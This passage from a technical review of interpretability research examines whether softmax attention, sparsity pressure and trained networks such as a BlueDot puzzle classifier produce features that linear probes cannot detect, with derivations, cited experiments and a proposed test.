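| 4 | 1+4, 4+4 | 2+4, 3+4, 4+4 |

With a 3 and a 4 in the context, head 0 attends to the 3 and head 1 to the 4, and 3+4 is the only pair that both promote. With two 3s, both heads attend to a 3, and 3+3 is the only pair that both promote. The process of elimination matters only for repeated tokens, because with two different tokens, each head could promote every pair containing the token it attends to, and the correct pair would still be the only one that both promote.

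### An additive solution to the same task

Greenspan and Wynroe presented this as a case of attention head superposition, in which a model has more attention patterns to implement than heads and spreads the patterns across its heads. Anthropic had proposed the idea using an earlier toy task, and later found that two heads could solve that task simply, with one making a prediction and the other subtracting it whenever it didn't apply.

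A commenter on the post thought that both cases were weaker than they looked. In the commenter's view, a model with two or more heads in Anthropic's task was only dividing the work in a natural way that the researchers had not thought of, and one head was enough for the new task. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between the two signal tokens, and each token's value adds 3 to the logit of its own double and 2 to each of the other three pairs that contain it. For two different tokens, the right pair gets $(2+2)/2 = 2$, each of the two doubles gets 1.5, and no other pair gets more than 1. For a repeated token, the double gets 3 and the next best pairs get 2. The right answer always has the highest logit, and scaling up the values can make the model arbitrarily confident.

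In this solution, the attention shares never depend on which signal tokens are present, so the contributions add. An ensemble of skip-trigrams can therefore solve the task, making the task much easier than Shlegeris's XOR. Greenspan and Wynroe had themselves noticed that one head was enough if its dimension was at least 4.

One of the two replied that the commenter was largely right and that spreading a computation over several heads is not sufficient for superposition, but added that models with two heads of dimension 4 or more still learned the opposite rankings instead of the additive solution. Whether or not this counts as superposition, training found a solution in which tokens interact on a task that doesn't require it. This is more direct evidence of how common such solutions are than another impossibility proof would be, but it comes from one small task, and the post describes its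 own analysis as far from exhaustive.

### Suppression by subtraction

The two-head model in Adhikari's name-matching task suppresses the wrong answer by different means. Each prompt gives two names, repeats one and ends with a marker, and the model must predict the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. A one-head model assigned about 50 per cent probability to each of the two names, while the two-head model got every sequence right.

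Adhikari compared each head's output with the vectors for the two names. The first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two vectors, and the second's mostly along the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs largely cancels the incorrect name's vector. Unlike softmax inhibition, this suppression is visible in an OV table, because the second head's output includes a negative multiple of the incorrect name's vector.

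The paper also reports that the third name determines which of the first two names the second head attends to. In a one-layer model, however, the scores of the first two names can't depend on the third, and the softmax preserves the ratio between their shares of attention. For any given pair of names in a given order, the third name can therefore shrink both shares but can't move attention from one to the other. The reported switch can only come from comparing, or averaging over, different pairs.

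### Learning XOR when a later step does the multiplication

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies a task that no additive rule can solve. The input is a string of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_i x_j$, the XOR of two of them, and the model has to learn which two.

Their model has one layer with two heads. Each position $k$ has a fixed random vector $v_k$ of dimension $m$, and each head has a trainable query vector $\theta$ of the same dimension. The first head's attention shares are

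$$\gamma_k = \frac{e^{v_k \cdot \theta}}{\sum_l e^{v_l \cdot \theta}},$$

and the second head's shares $\tilde\gamma_k$ come from its own query in the same way. The model's output is

$$f(x) = -\Big(\sum_k \gamma_k x_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \tilde\gamma_k x_k\Big).$$

If one head attends only to position $i$ and the other only to position $j$, the output equals the label. The two queries start as exact opposites so that the heads do not both learn to attend to the same bit.

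Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the softmax with two substitutes that lack its normalising denominator: linear attention, which uses the scores themselves as weights, and erf attention, which passes each score separately through an S-shaped function. They trained each version 50 times with $d = 30$ and $m = 20$, first with the very large learning rate that they recommend on theoretical grounds ($m^{3/2}d^2$, or about 80,000). Always answering 0 gives a squared error of 1, the benchmark for having learned nothing.

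| Attention | Result at the large learning rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax | Almost every run converged within the first few passes through the data, with shares near 1 on the two relevant bits |
| Linear | Loss fluctuated around 0.5; about half the runs converged, and much later |
| Erf | Loss stayed around 0.9 in most runs |

At a more ordinary learning rate of 2, the softmax heads still specialised, but more gradually, and both substitutes failed to converge in more than half of the runs.

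The accompanying theorem applies when $m \ge (\log d)^4$. After a single gradient step computed on the full distribution of inputs, the loss on every input tends to zero as $d$ grows, with high probability over the random starting vectors. The model has only $2m$ trainable parameters, whereas an ordinary feed-forward network needs a number at least proportional to $d$. The method also worked in the experiments above with $m = 20$, although the theorem requires $m$ to be at least $(\log 30)^4$, or about 134 with natural logarithms.

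The attention shares depend only on positions, not on the bits, so after training each head is a linear function of the input that copies one bit. The model computes the XOR after the attention layer, using a fixed multiplication of two bits that Han and Ghoshdastidar wrote in by hand. In a follow-up on the parity of three bits, they replaced this multiplication with a trainable two-layer network. Training became much less reliable, and with 100 input bits it succeeded only at the largest embedding dimension they tried.

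This result concerns how the softmax helps a model find the right tokens. Competition between positions sharpens the attention during training, but after training, flipping a bit does not change how much attention any position receives. In Shlegeris's construction, by contrast, the first token determines which head attends to the second, and the model needs no multiplication afterwards.

### A softmax in its nearly linear range

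Even when attention shares depend on the content of the tokens, the result can still be a linear function of the input. Ziming Liu (2026), in *Physics 1*, trained a model to predict the next position of an object moving at constant speed from its last two positions, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The answer, $2x_1 - x_0$, is linear, but an attention head with constant shares can't compute it. Attention shares are positive and sum to one, so such a head can only produce a constant times a weighted average of the two positions, and the two coefficients always have the same sign.

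Liu simplified the model until it had a single one-dimensional head, a positional embedding for each of the two inputs and no MLP. It learned the task with a mean squared error of about 0.001. (Many random starting points failed. Liu deliberately picked ones that worked, since the aim was to see how such a model could do it at all.)

The share of attention on the latest position turned out to be almost exactly a linear function of the inputs:

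$$\alpha_1 \approx 0.300 + 0.068\,x_1 - 0.006\,x_0, \qquad R^2 = 0.996.$$

To see how this produces a minus sign, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the positional embeddings and ignore the tiny $x_0$ term, so that $\alpha_1 = a + b x_1$. The head averages the inputs together with their embeddings:

$$(1-\alpha_1)(x_0 + p_0) + \alpha_1(x_1 + p_1) = \text{const} + (1-a)\,x_0 + \big[a + b(p_1 - p_0)\big]x_1 + b\,x_1(x_1 - x_0).$$

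The coefficient of $x_0$ is positive. The coefficient of $x_1$ is negative if $p_1$ is far enough below $p_0$, because a larger $x_1$ then moves attention towards the lower embedding. A negative value weight flips both signs. Without its quadratic terms, Liu's trained model computes $0.171x_1 - 0.088x_0$, whose coefficients are close to the required ratio of 2 to −1.

The last term of the expansion is a small error that the model cannot remove entirely, so Liu concludes that attention can only approximate uniform motion. The latest position does change how much attention the earlier one gets, but the model uses only a short, nearly straight stretch of the softmax curve, so the resulting function is nearly linear. A softmax, or even attention shares that vary with the input, is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything non-linearly.

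A month earlier, Liu's *Sparse attention 2* (2026) described a model that makes much stronger use of the softmax. The model reads two tokens and has to output the first, without positional embeddings to mark their order. Training placed the token embeddings on a circle and made the attention score between two tokens a large negative multiple of their dot product. On a circle, a token's dot product with itself is the largest possible, so the current token always gives itself the lowest score and attention goes to the other token. The current token therefore affects the output by directing attention away from itself. With more than two tokens, the rule still excludes the current token but doesn't distinguish between the earlier ones.

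### Attention features spread over heads in language models

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for attention superposition in real language models. A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024 had made the idea more plausible. The model had to reproduce five attention patterns with two heads. Provided that what each pattern copied was sparse, it arranged the patterns much as the toy networks in the first section arranged features in fewer dimensions than there were features.

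Jermyn and colleagues mainly used multitoken transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. In the multitoken version, each feature reads from one position and writes to another, moving between them through a weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. They trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, then trained a restricted version in which each feature had to use a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

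Part of this gap is expected, since a feature that can use any combination of heads can also use just one. The team said the result moderately increased their confidence in attention superposition. They also found signs that attention features extend over several layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error.

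They looked for a division of attention features by size but did not find one. A skip-trigram only needs to move one dimension of information, while an induction feature, which continues a repeated passage by copying what came next the last time, might need to move many. If these were distinct families, features with similar head weights should form many small clusters and a few large ones, but cluster sizes followed a smooth power law.

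Jermyn and colleagues also could not explain why heads attend where they do. They tried to rebuild the attention scores from simple features, each comparing one direction in the query with one direction in the key. No version matched the real attention patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspected that the features were too simple, rather than badly trained.

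Softmax inhibition would show up in the attention patterns, which the transcoders take as given from the original model. They therefore miss it for the same reason as Elhage and colleagues' frozen-attention thought experiment. The evidence for features spread over heads concerns how heads combine linearly once the patterns are fixed, so it neither supports nor contradicts the existence of features that act through the softmax denominator. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later introduced a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of interactions between features.

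### Which of these models represent something non-linearly

In most of these cases, the computation is non-linear but its result is linear. Adhikari's second head writes the contrast between the two names along a direction. In the XOR model, the outputs of the two heads are the corners of a square, which is only the weak kind of example from the first section. Liu's model of motion outputs its prediction as a single number.

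Greenspan and Wynroe's main model probably belongs with them. For example, under the strict rankings above, the feature "there is a 3 in the context" is true exactly when at least one head attends to a 3. Each of the two heads can write four different vectors, one per signal token. An 11-dimensional stream has room for all eight vectors to be linearly independent. If they are, some direction gives 1 for each head that attends to a 3 and 0 for each head that doesn't. A probe along that direction finds the feature perfectly, even though the heads had to compare tokens to produce it.

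The same task also produces a real non-linear representation in a model that the post mentions only briefly, which has two heads of dimension 1 and also solves the task perfectly. Each head adds a single number times a fixed vector, so everything the model has learned about the two signal tokens lies in a plane. Since the model always gives the right answer, the plane contains enough information to tell whether each of the tokens 1 to 4 is present, but no set of four linear probes can read out all four.

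To see why, suppose that such probes exist, and let $f_k$ be the score of probe $k$ minus its cut-off, so that it is positive when token $k$ is present and negative otherwise. The slope of each $f_k$ in the plane has two components, so making the four slopes cancel imposes two conditions on four weights $\beta_k$. This leaves a two-dimensional family of weights for which $\sum_k \beta_k f_k$ is constant. Moving continuously within this family from one set of weights to its negative swaps the numbers of positive and negative weights, so at some point there are at most two of each. Suppose that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are zero or more, and $\beta_3$ and $\beta_4$ are zero or less. Every non-zero term of the sum is then positive in a context with tokens 1 and 2, and negative in a context with tokens 3 and 4. The sum therefore cannot be constant, so at least one of the four features has no perfect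 linear probe.

An imperfect probe might still do well on this model, but nobody seems to have tried one. Unlike the failure in the previous section's carrier example, this one comes from squeezing four features into two dimensions, and any mechanism that filled the plane with the same ten answers would cause it. None of these experiments has yet produced a trained model in which a token acts only through softmax inhibition and a linear probe misses it for that reason.

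## Whether sparsity pressure produces non-linear representations

In the worked example of softmax inhibition, token B suppresses every carrier in a head through one number, its attention score, and writes nothing itself. Training that rewards sparsity might therefore favour such encodings, and B would then have no direction for a linear probe to find.

A limited search of papers, forum posts and news from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains a one-layer transformer with and without a sparsity penalty and shows that the penalty makes the model switch to softmax inhibition. There is therefore little direct evidence that sparsity pressure produces non-linear representations, and the claim has to be judged from experiments designed for other purposes.

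Liu's *Sparse attention 5* describes a similar case. The post studies a one-layer attention-only transformer on data where each token is drawn independently at random, so earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. The ideal attention shares would all be zero, but the softmax forces them to add up to one. A start token can act as an attention sink, meaning that it absorbs the unwanted attention. If its value is near zero, it influences the output only through the denominator, as B does. But the start token appears in every text, so a probe couldn't look for it as a feature. The benefit is also different, since in Liu's account the token gives a head somewhere harmless to attend and doesn't save weights or activations.

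The word "sparsity" also covers pressures that may have different effects: rare features in the data, a limit on how many of a model's units are active at once, or a limit on how many of its weights are nonzero.

### Rare features in the data

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks that packed more features into the same two dimensions when the features were rarer. The smallest possible case shows why. Two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each active with probability $p$, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network must compress them into one number $h$ and reconstruct both from it, with squared error as the loss.

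It could give up on one feature. If it stores only $x_1$ and always guesses the average for $x_2$, the expected error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store the two in opposite directions:

$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

This has no error unless both features are active at once, and its expected error is $p^2/3$. Storing both features gives a lower expected error than storing only one whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, the error is about nine times smaller (0.003 against 0.031).

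*Alternative Models of Superposition* drops two assumptions behind this result, the ReLU and the squared-error loss. The ReLU matters because it turns unwanted negative outputs into zeros. Without it, the network would rebuild a lone $x_1$ as $(x_1, -x_1)$, and the squared error would punish the second number heavily. In the case above, the expected error would rise to $2p/3$, which is worse than dropping a feature no matter how rare the features are. (Rescaling the outputs and adding constants only brings it level.)

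Negative outputs do no harm if the loss only requires the right output to be the highest. Suppose 100 features sit at equal distances around a circle and one is active at a time. Without a ReLU, the output for each feature is the cosine of its angle from the active one, so the right feature gets 1 and its neighbours get 0.998. The right output is always the highest, and larger weights can widen the margin. Language models are closer to this setting, because their final softmax compares logits. One commenter on *Alternative Models of Superposition* nevertheless doubted that such a loss applies to the toy setting. The discussion also drew a parallel to modern Hopfield networks, which are memory models whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

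In all these variants the storage is linear. In $h = x_1 - x_2$, each feature contributes a fixed vector regardless of the other feature's value, and only the read-out needs a ReLU. Linear probes work better as the features get rarer. A case with $x_1$ active has a higher $h$ than every case without it, unless $x_2$ is also active and larger. That happens in a fraction $p/2$ of the positive cases, so the AUC is at least $1 - p/2$, or 0.95 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.995 at $p = 0.01$. Rare features push a network towards storing more features linearly, in overlapping directions that linear probes can still detect.

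Researchers disagree about how much superposition occurs in real networks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer but not in its MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and partly because the residual stream has a greater need for compression. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an image network used in early interpretability work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent are in a network with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data.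 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay important but partly overstated, and notes that its figures for language models don't come from a like-for-like comparison. The dispute is about whether unrelated features share neurons, and neither answer would make the representations non-linear, because features that share neurons can still combine by addition.

### Competition between neurons

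Elhage and colleagues built a limit on active units into the MLP layer in 2022. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, takes the place of the ReLU. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives the formula as

$$\sigma(u) = u \odot \text{softmax}(u),$$

where $u$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in the layer and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A neuron with a large input drives down the outputs of all the others, much as a token with a high score does in an attention head.

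In a SoLU layer with four neurons, the input $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, concentrated on one neuron, becomes $(3.79, 0, 0, 0)$ and loses little of its length. The input $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, spread over two, becomes $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$ and loses almost two thirds. A model therefore does better if it gives each important feature its own neuron. In the original blinded tests, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 60 per cent of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

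But Elhage and colleagues also had to add a layer normalisation after the SoLU to maintain the models' performance, and this can restore features that the SoLU has suppressed. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and rescales the vector to a standard length. In the example, it turns $(3.79, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$ and $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$ into $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The first vector was seven times as long as the second, but after normalisation their lengths are equal. A model can therefore spread features over many neurons at small magnitudes, and the normalisation will enlarge them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this "smuggling" and suggests that local constraints may leave a network's incentive to compress intact.

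Features hidden in this way survive only on tokens where no neuron fires strongly. Suppose the fourth neuron does fire strongly, so the input is $(1, 1, 0, 4)$. The first two neurons now output 0.045 each instead of 0.37. Layer normalisation cannot undo this, because it rescales the strong neuron along with the weak ones. After normalisation, the gap between the first two neurons and the silent third one is 0.03 instead of 2.

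In a SoLU layer, then, how strongly one feature comes through depends on which others are active, so features do not strictly add. In most cases a linear probe would still find the suppressor, since a neuron with a large input also has a large output. The exception would be a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. It would shrink the contributions of all the others and write nothing to the residual stream, exactly as B does in an attention head. (A probe on the neurons themselves would find it at once.)

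SoLU is the clearest known case in which pressure towards sparse activations moved information to where researchers were not looking. But it is poor evidence that models develop softmax inhibition in response to such pressure, because the designers built in the softmax and the models learned a way around it.

### Models with few non-zero weights

The closest existing test of what sparse weights do to a transformer is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After every training step they zeroed all but the largest entries in each matrix, which left only about one weight in a thousand non-zero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where one part of the network reads or writes, which put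 mild pressure on the activations to be sparse.

Gao and colleagues pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between two ways to continue a line of code. The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. They then worked out three circuits by hand. None has a token that does what B does, but two contain parts of the mechanism.

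One circuit, with only 9 non-zero weights, closes strings with the matching single or double quotation mark. An early MLP layer computes a "quote detector", which is positive on both kinds of opening quote, and a "quote type", which is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the quote detector to determine where to attend, and copies the quote type from that position.

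The two opening quotes are opposed carriers, like $+v$ and $-v$ in the worked example. Weight sparsity gives a reason for this arrangement, since both answers can share one value channel. The arrangement also means that no linear probe on the head's output could detect a suppressor token, provided that the two quote types are equally common. The circuit that Gao and colleagues describe has no suppressor, but it suggests that ordinary training of a sparse model can produce the opposed carriers, which are half of the worked example.

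Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 gives every token nearly the same attention score, so it averages over the context. Only opening brackets have a nonzero value, $v$, in the relevant channel, so with $k$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the head writes $(k/n)\,v$. Later layers use the size of this output as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.

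Every other token adds nothing to the sum but increases $n$, so one more such token multiplies the output by $n/(n+1)$. This is softmax inhibition with equal scores, and $n/(n+1)$ is the factor $g$ from the earlier derivation in that case. Some tokens in a trained weight-sparse model therefore affect a channel only through the softmax denominator.

The effect is a defect, however, and sparsity does not explain it. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a very long list would dilute the depth signal until the model closed a nested list with one bracket too few. The full model made this mistake, but so did dense models of similar ability. The dilution is also less hidden than B in the worked example, because all brackets write with the same sign. A linear probe on the channel would confuse long contexts with shallow lists, but it would usually do better than guessing.

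A head in layer 4 then turns the diluted count into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an attention sink, which in these models is a learned constant in the softmax denominator rather than a token. The nesting depth sets the query. In a flat list, the scores stay far below the sink, which takes nearly all the attention, and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, the scores rise far above the sink, and the head writes a positive number to a channel that means "close with two brackets". The model clearly uses suppression through the denominator here, but the suppressor is the same in every text, and the result is a linear feature in a single channel.

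Gao and colleagues also tested how much the circuits depend on the size of their activations. They replaced every activation in a circuit with a two-valued switch and measured how much worse the circuit performed. At a fixed model size, circuits lost less performance in models with more non-zero weights. This could mean that sparse weights make a model store more information in activation magnitudes, as the depth channel does. But with the number of non-zero weights fixed, circuits also lost less performance in larger models, where a smaller share of the weights is non-zero. Gao and colleagues call the results very noisy, and the two trends do not show a consistent effect of sparsity. Storing information in a magnitude also does not by itself make a representation non-linear under Olah's definition.

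Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are hard to study separately. In the same models, activations in the residual stream became sparser as Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, so an encoding that appeared under a weight penalty might be a response to sparse activations.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports suppression in another model built for interpretability research, again without showing that it happens in attention. For 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, it divides the probability that a small circuit of neurons assigns to the target word by the probability the full model assigns. With 20 neurons, the ratio averages 1.01. A ratio above 1 means that the omitted neurons lower the word's probability on balance. They could do this by writing a negative multiple of the word's direction, as the second head in Adhikari's name-matching model did, and a linear method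 would detect that.

Sparsity penalties can also be applied to attention itself. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that cut the attention connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters to about 0.4 per cent of the original number without increasing the loss. It is hard to tell how such a penalty affects softmax inhibition without knowing whether a token that loses its connection still counts in the softmax denominator. If it does, it can go on suppressing other tokens without adding to the penalty. Otherwise, each token that suppresses others needs a connection, which is penalized.

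### Whether pruning would preserve a suppressor

The weight-sparse circuits may lack a token like B because the models have none, or because pruning removed it. Gao and colleagues' method freezes every deleted unit at its average activation. If it deletes the key channel that gives B its high score, B gets the same average score in every text, so the circuit no longer responds to it. The circuit can still pass the test if the texts for the task rarely differ in whether they contain B.

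Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet causal scrubbing, a stricter standard of faithfulness. Among other things, it requires that a circuit still work when a supposedly irrelevant unit is given its value from any other text, not only its average. In their early tests, this was much harder to satisfy. They argue that averages are unlikely to make a wrong circuit look right, and they checked that removing the circuit's own units ruins the model's performance on the task.

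In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) found that pruning could produce a circuit with low loss even for a nonsensical task. Some of the pruned circuits used units for different purposes than the original model did, or behaved very differently on inputs slightly outside the range used for pruning. Drori points out that earlier work had given reason for suspicion, because similar methods can find subnetworks that perform well on vision tasks in networks with random weights.

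Drori also found that some pruned circuits solved their task with uniform attention, although the original model's attention was non-uniform in ways that mattered. With uniform attention, no token can suppress others more than any other token does, so pruning can remove softmax inhibition and still return a small circuit that looks convincing. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because Gao and colleagues tested their prediction about long lists on the unpruned model. For the other circuits, the absence of a suppressor is only weak evidence that the original model lacks one.

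### How many weights suppression takes

The theoretical case for the claim is an argument about cost. Nobody appears to have published it in this form, so what follows is a derivation and not a finding. Suppose a model has a head that responds to $n$ different carriers, and that it should ignore all of them when B is present. Suppose also that each token has its own channel in the residual stream and that the query is already in place. One can then count the additional non-zero weights that B requires:

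| How the model makes B cancel the carriers | Extra non-zero weights | For 100 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| B takes the attention (softmax inhibition) | 1 | 1 |
| An MLP neuron computes "carrier without B" for each carrier | $3n + 3$ | 303 |
| Two MLP neurons switch off a channel that all carriers share | 9 | 9 |
| B directly promotes the answer that is right without carriers | 3 | 3 |

Softmax inhibition needs one key weight to give B its high score, and B's value can stay at zero. A separate linear feature for each combination needs a neuron with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight for every carrier, plus a key, a value and an output weight to bring B to the current position. On these weight counts alone, a penalty on non-zero weights should strongly favour softmax inhibition, the non-linear encoding.

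The other rows weaken the argument. If the carriers share a channel, as the two quotation marks do in Gao and colleagues' circuit, the model can switch off the channel instead of handling each carrier separately. Two neurons are enough for a channel value $z$:

$$\text{ReLU}(z - Mb) - \text{ReLU}(-z - Mb)$$

This equals $z$ when B is absent ($b = 0$). When B is present ($b = 1$), it equals zero as long as $M$ is at least the maximum value of $z$. Computing it takes six weights, plus three more to copy B, regardless of the number of carriers. Softmax inhibition still needs fewer weights, but the difference no longer grows with the number of carriers.

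If the right answer when there are no carriers is always the same token, B can promote that token directly with three weights. B then has its own direction, which a linear probe would find. The argument from the number of weights therefore applies only when that answer varies from text to text.

A one-layer attention-only model also has no MLP neurons, which rules out the two middle rows. The model can't build separate features, so the choice is between softmax inhibition and direct promotion. The "one weight against hundreds" argument for inhibition applies to deeper models, where a later layer could build those features.

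The argument also assumes that the penalty depends only on the number of weights, not their size. If 1,000 other tokens each have a score of 0, B needs a score of about 12 to suppress them by 99 per cent. A penalty that grows with weight size, such as the weight decay that Gao and colleagues used alongside their sparsity constraint, discourages such a high score.

Other details of their training method would weaken the incentive further. Each matrix had to have the same fraction of non-zero entries, so a weight saved in the value matrix could not be used in the MLP. They also usually kept at least four non-zero weights for every neuron and attention channel to stop units from going dead, and a model gains nothing from saving a weight that the method would have kept anyway.

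Finally, the argument covers only suppression. If a later layer uses information about B for another purpose, the model needs a nonzero value weight and output weight to carry that information, even though both add to the sparsity penalty. B then has a direction. Sparsity could at most favour a non-linear encoding for tokens that only suppress, and it is unclear how many tokens in natural text are like that.

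### An experiment that could settle it

A suitable task would discourage direct promotion without making it impossible. Suppose a model has to answer P or N, and each text contains one of two carriers. If B is absent, the right answer is P for carrier 1 and N for carrier 2. If B is present, the model should ignore the carrier and answer P when the current token is $Q_1$ and N when it is $Q_2$. All eight combinations of carrier, current token, and presence or absence of B are equally common.

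One head can do this through softmax inhibition, with a single key weight producing the whole effect of B. Suppose that, with the scores from the worked example, the carriers shift the log-odds of P against N by $\pm 8.8$ without B and $\pm 0.5$ with it, and that the current token contributes $\pm 3$ through the bigram table. The carrier then decides the answer unless B is present, in which case the current token does.

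Without competition for attention, B would have to push towards P after $Q_1$ and towards N after $Q_2$. A single head cannot do both, because B's value in that head is fixed and its share of attention is never negative. The model would need two heads that attend to B with opposite values, which would use about eight weights if each head has its own query, key, value and output weight. The experiment needs a model that could learn either solution, such as one with three heads. With only one head, even a dense model would have to use inhibition, so the comparison would be uninformative.

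The experimenter would train many copies from different random starting points and vary the number of non-zero weights. Separate runs would penalise active units, or make B rarer in the data, so that each pressure could show its own effect. For each trained model one would record B's score and the length of its value vector, then fit a linear probe for B on the final residual stream. If the model uses pure inhibition, the probe should have an AUC of 0.5, as in the worked example. (This leaves out layer normalisation, which a first version of the experiment could omit.)

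A low AUC would not be enough, since a model might not respond to B at all. The experiment would also have to lower B's attention score by hand, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the model goes back to answering according to the carrier. Because a sparsity penalty usually makes a model worse at its task, the sparse models should be compared with dense models that have a similar loss.

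If the claim is right, the dense models should often write B along a direction of its own, and more of them should switch to pure inhibition as the penalty increases. But the dense models might equally well use inhibition just as often, and there is already a hint of this in the results on small models. Greenspan and Wynroe's heads learned to compete for attention on a task that an additive solution could handle, and their post mentions no penalty for non-zero weights.

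## Two trained networks with features that linear probes cannot find

Two trained networks demonstrably use features that linear probes miss. One is a small text classifier from a 2026 competition, and the other is a recurrent network trained to repeat short sequences. Neither is an attention model, and none of the attention models discussed so far is a trained network shown to use such a feature.

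### The eight-feature puzzle

The classifier comes from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained the classifier to predict eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it names a person, mentions a food or is phrased as a question. BlueDot told entrants that seven of the features each have their own direction after a particular layer and that one does not. Entrants had to identify that feature, explain how the network encodes it, and train another network with an even weirder encoding. More than a hundred people sent in correct answers, and most of the numbers below come from working that several of them published.

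A small pretrained transformer with fixed weights, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the text into 384 numbers by averaging its outputs over the tokens. A five-layer MLP with ReLUs takes these numbers and outputs eight probabilities, one for each feature. The layer in question is in the middle of this MLP and has 64 neurons.

For each feature, one entrant trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe on that layer. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of about 0.995 or higher. For the eighth, "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network probe had an AUC of 0.987. The classifier predicts every feature with more than 95 per cent accuracy, so the information about countries must pass through this layer.

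The entrant then checked whether "country" was just a combination of other features. If it were the XOR of "food" and "person", say, and the layer stored those two linearly, this would be only the weak kind of example from the first section. The other seven features form 21 pairs. For each pair, the entrant measured how often its XOR, AND and OR agreed with the "country" label. The best of these 63 combinations agreed 51.2 per cent of the time, so "country" is not a simple function of any two other features. (The check did not cover combinations of three or more.)

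### Finding the encoding

The entrant next tried several simple geometric rules. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right 49.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that texts with and without a country have nearly the same average. Ranking texts by the length of their activation vectors, shortest first, worked better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts with a country tend to have shorter vectors.

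A quadratic rule worked much better. The entrant reduced the activations to their eight directions of greatest variation and fitted a score of the form

$$s(x) = x^\top A x + w^\top x + b,$$

which reached an AUC of 0.97. The matrix $A$ can be broken down into perpendicular axes, each with a number that measures how strongly the squared distance along it affects the score. One axis had more than three times the weight of any other, and its number was negative, so a text scores as "country" when its activation lies near the middle of that axis.

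This axis is close to the direction for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. Texts that mention food fall on one side of the middle and texts without food fall on the other, while texts that mention a country fall closer to the middle on both sides. The sign of the projection therefore indicates food and its size indicates country, as in the worked example of softmax inhibition. The two labels are almost unrelated in the data (the four combinations occur 365 to 386 times each), so the network is not using a correlation between foods and countries.

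Another entrant found that a plane describes the encoding slightly better than a line. They trained a probe that compressed the 64 numbers into a few before predicting "country". The probe was 94.7 per cent accurate with one number and 97.3 per cent accurate with two, which matched a probe with access to all 64. The single axis is a projection of the resulting plane onto a line. In the plane, the direction from the centre gives the combination of food and sentiment, and the distance from the centre gives "country".

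The same entrant tested whether the classifier uses the distance, which a probe alone cannot show. Moving the activations of texts without a country towards the centre, while leaving the other 62 dimensions unchanged, switched the classifier's answer to "country" 82 per cent of the time. Moving the activations of texts with a country outwards switched the answer to "no country" 99 per cent of the time. Each edit changed only about 1 per cent of the predictions for the other seven features. When the entrant gave every text the same average position in the plane, accuracy on "country" fell to 50.1 per cent, so the layer had no other usable copy of the feature.

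Roughly, the layer stores food and sentiment as a vector in the plane and multiplies that vector by a factor below one when the text mentions a country. Softmax inhibition has the same form, with the suppressor's factor $g$ in place of the country's. "Country" has no fixed vector to add, because its effect on the activation points one way in texts about food and roughly the opposite way in other texts. The linear representation hypothesis's claims about sums and linear read-out are both false here.

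A linear method can still find the feature if it treats texts with and without food differently. A third entrant projected each activation onto an axis and reversed the sign for texts without food. A linear probe then recovered "country" with 93 per cent accuracy, up from 43 per cent. A researcher who happened to split the data by food would have had a good chance of finding "country" with ordinary linear probes.

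### Whether the encoding was planted

BlueDot does not say in the puzzle how it produced the encoding. It needed a network with exactly one non-linear feature, and the entries suggest that BlueDot trained the network to have one.

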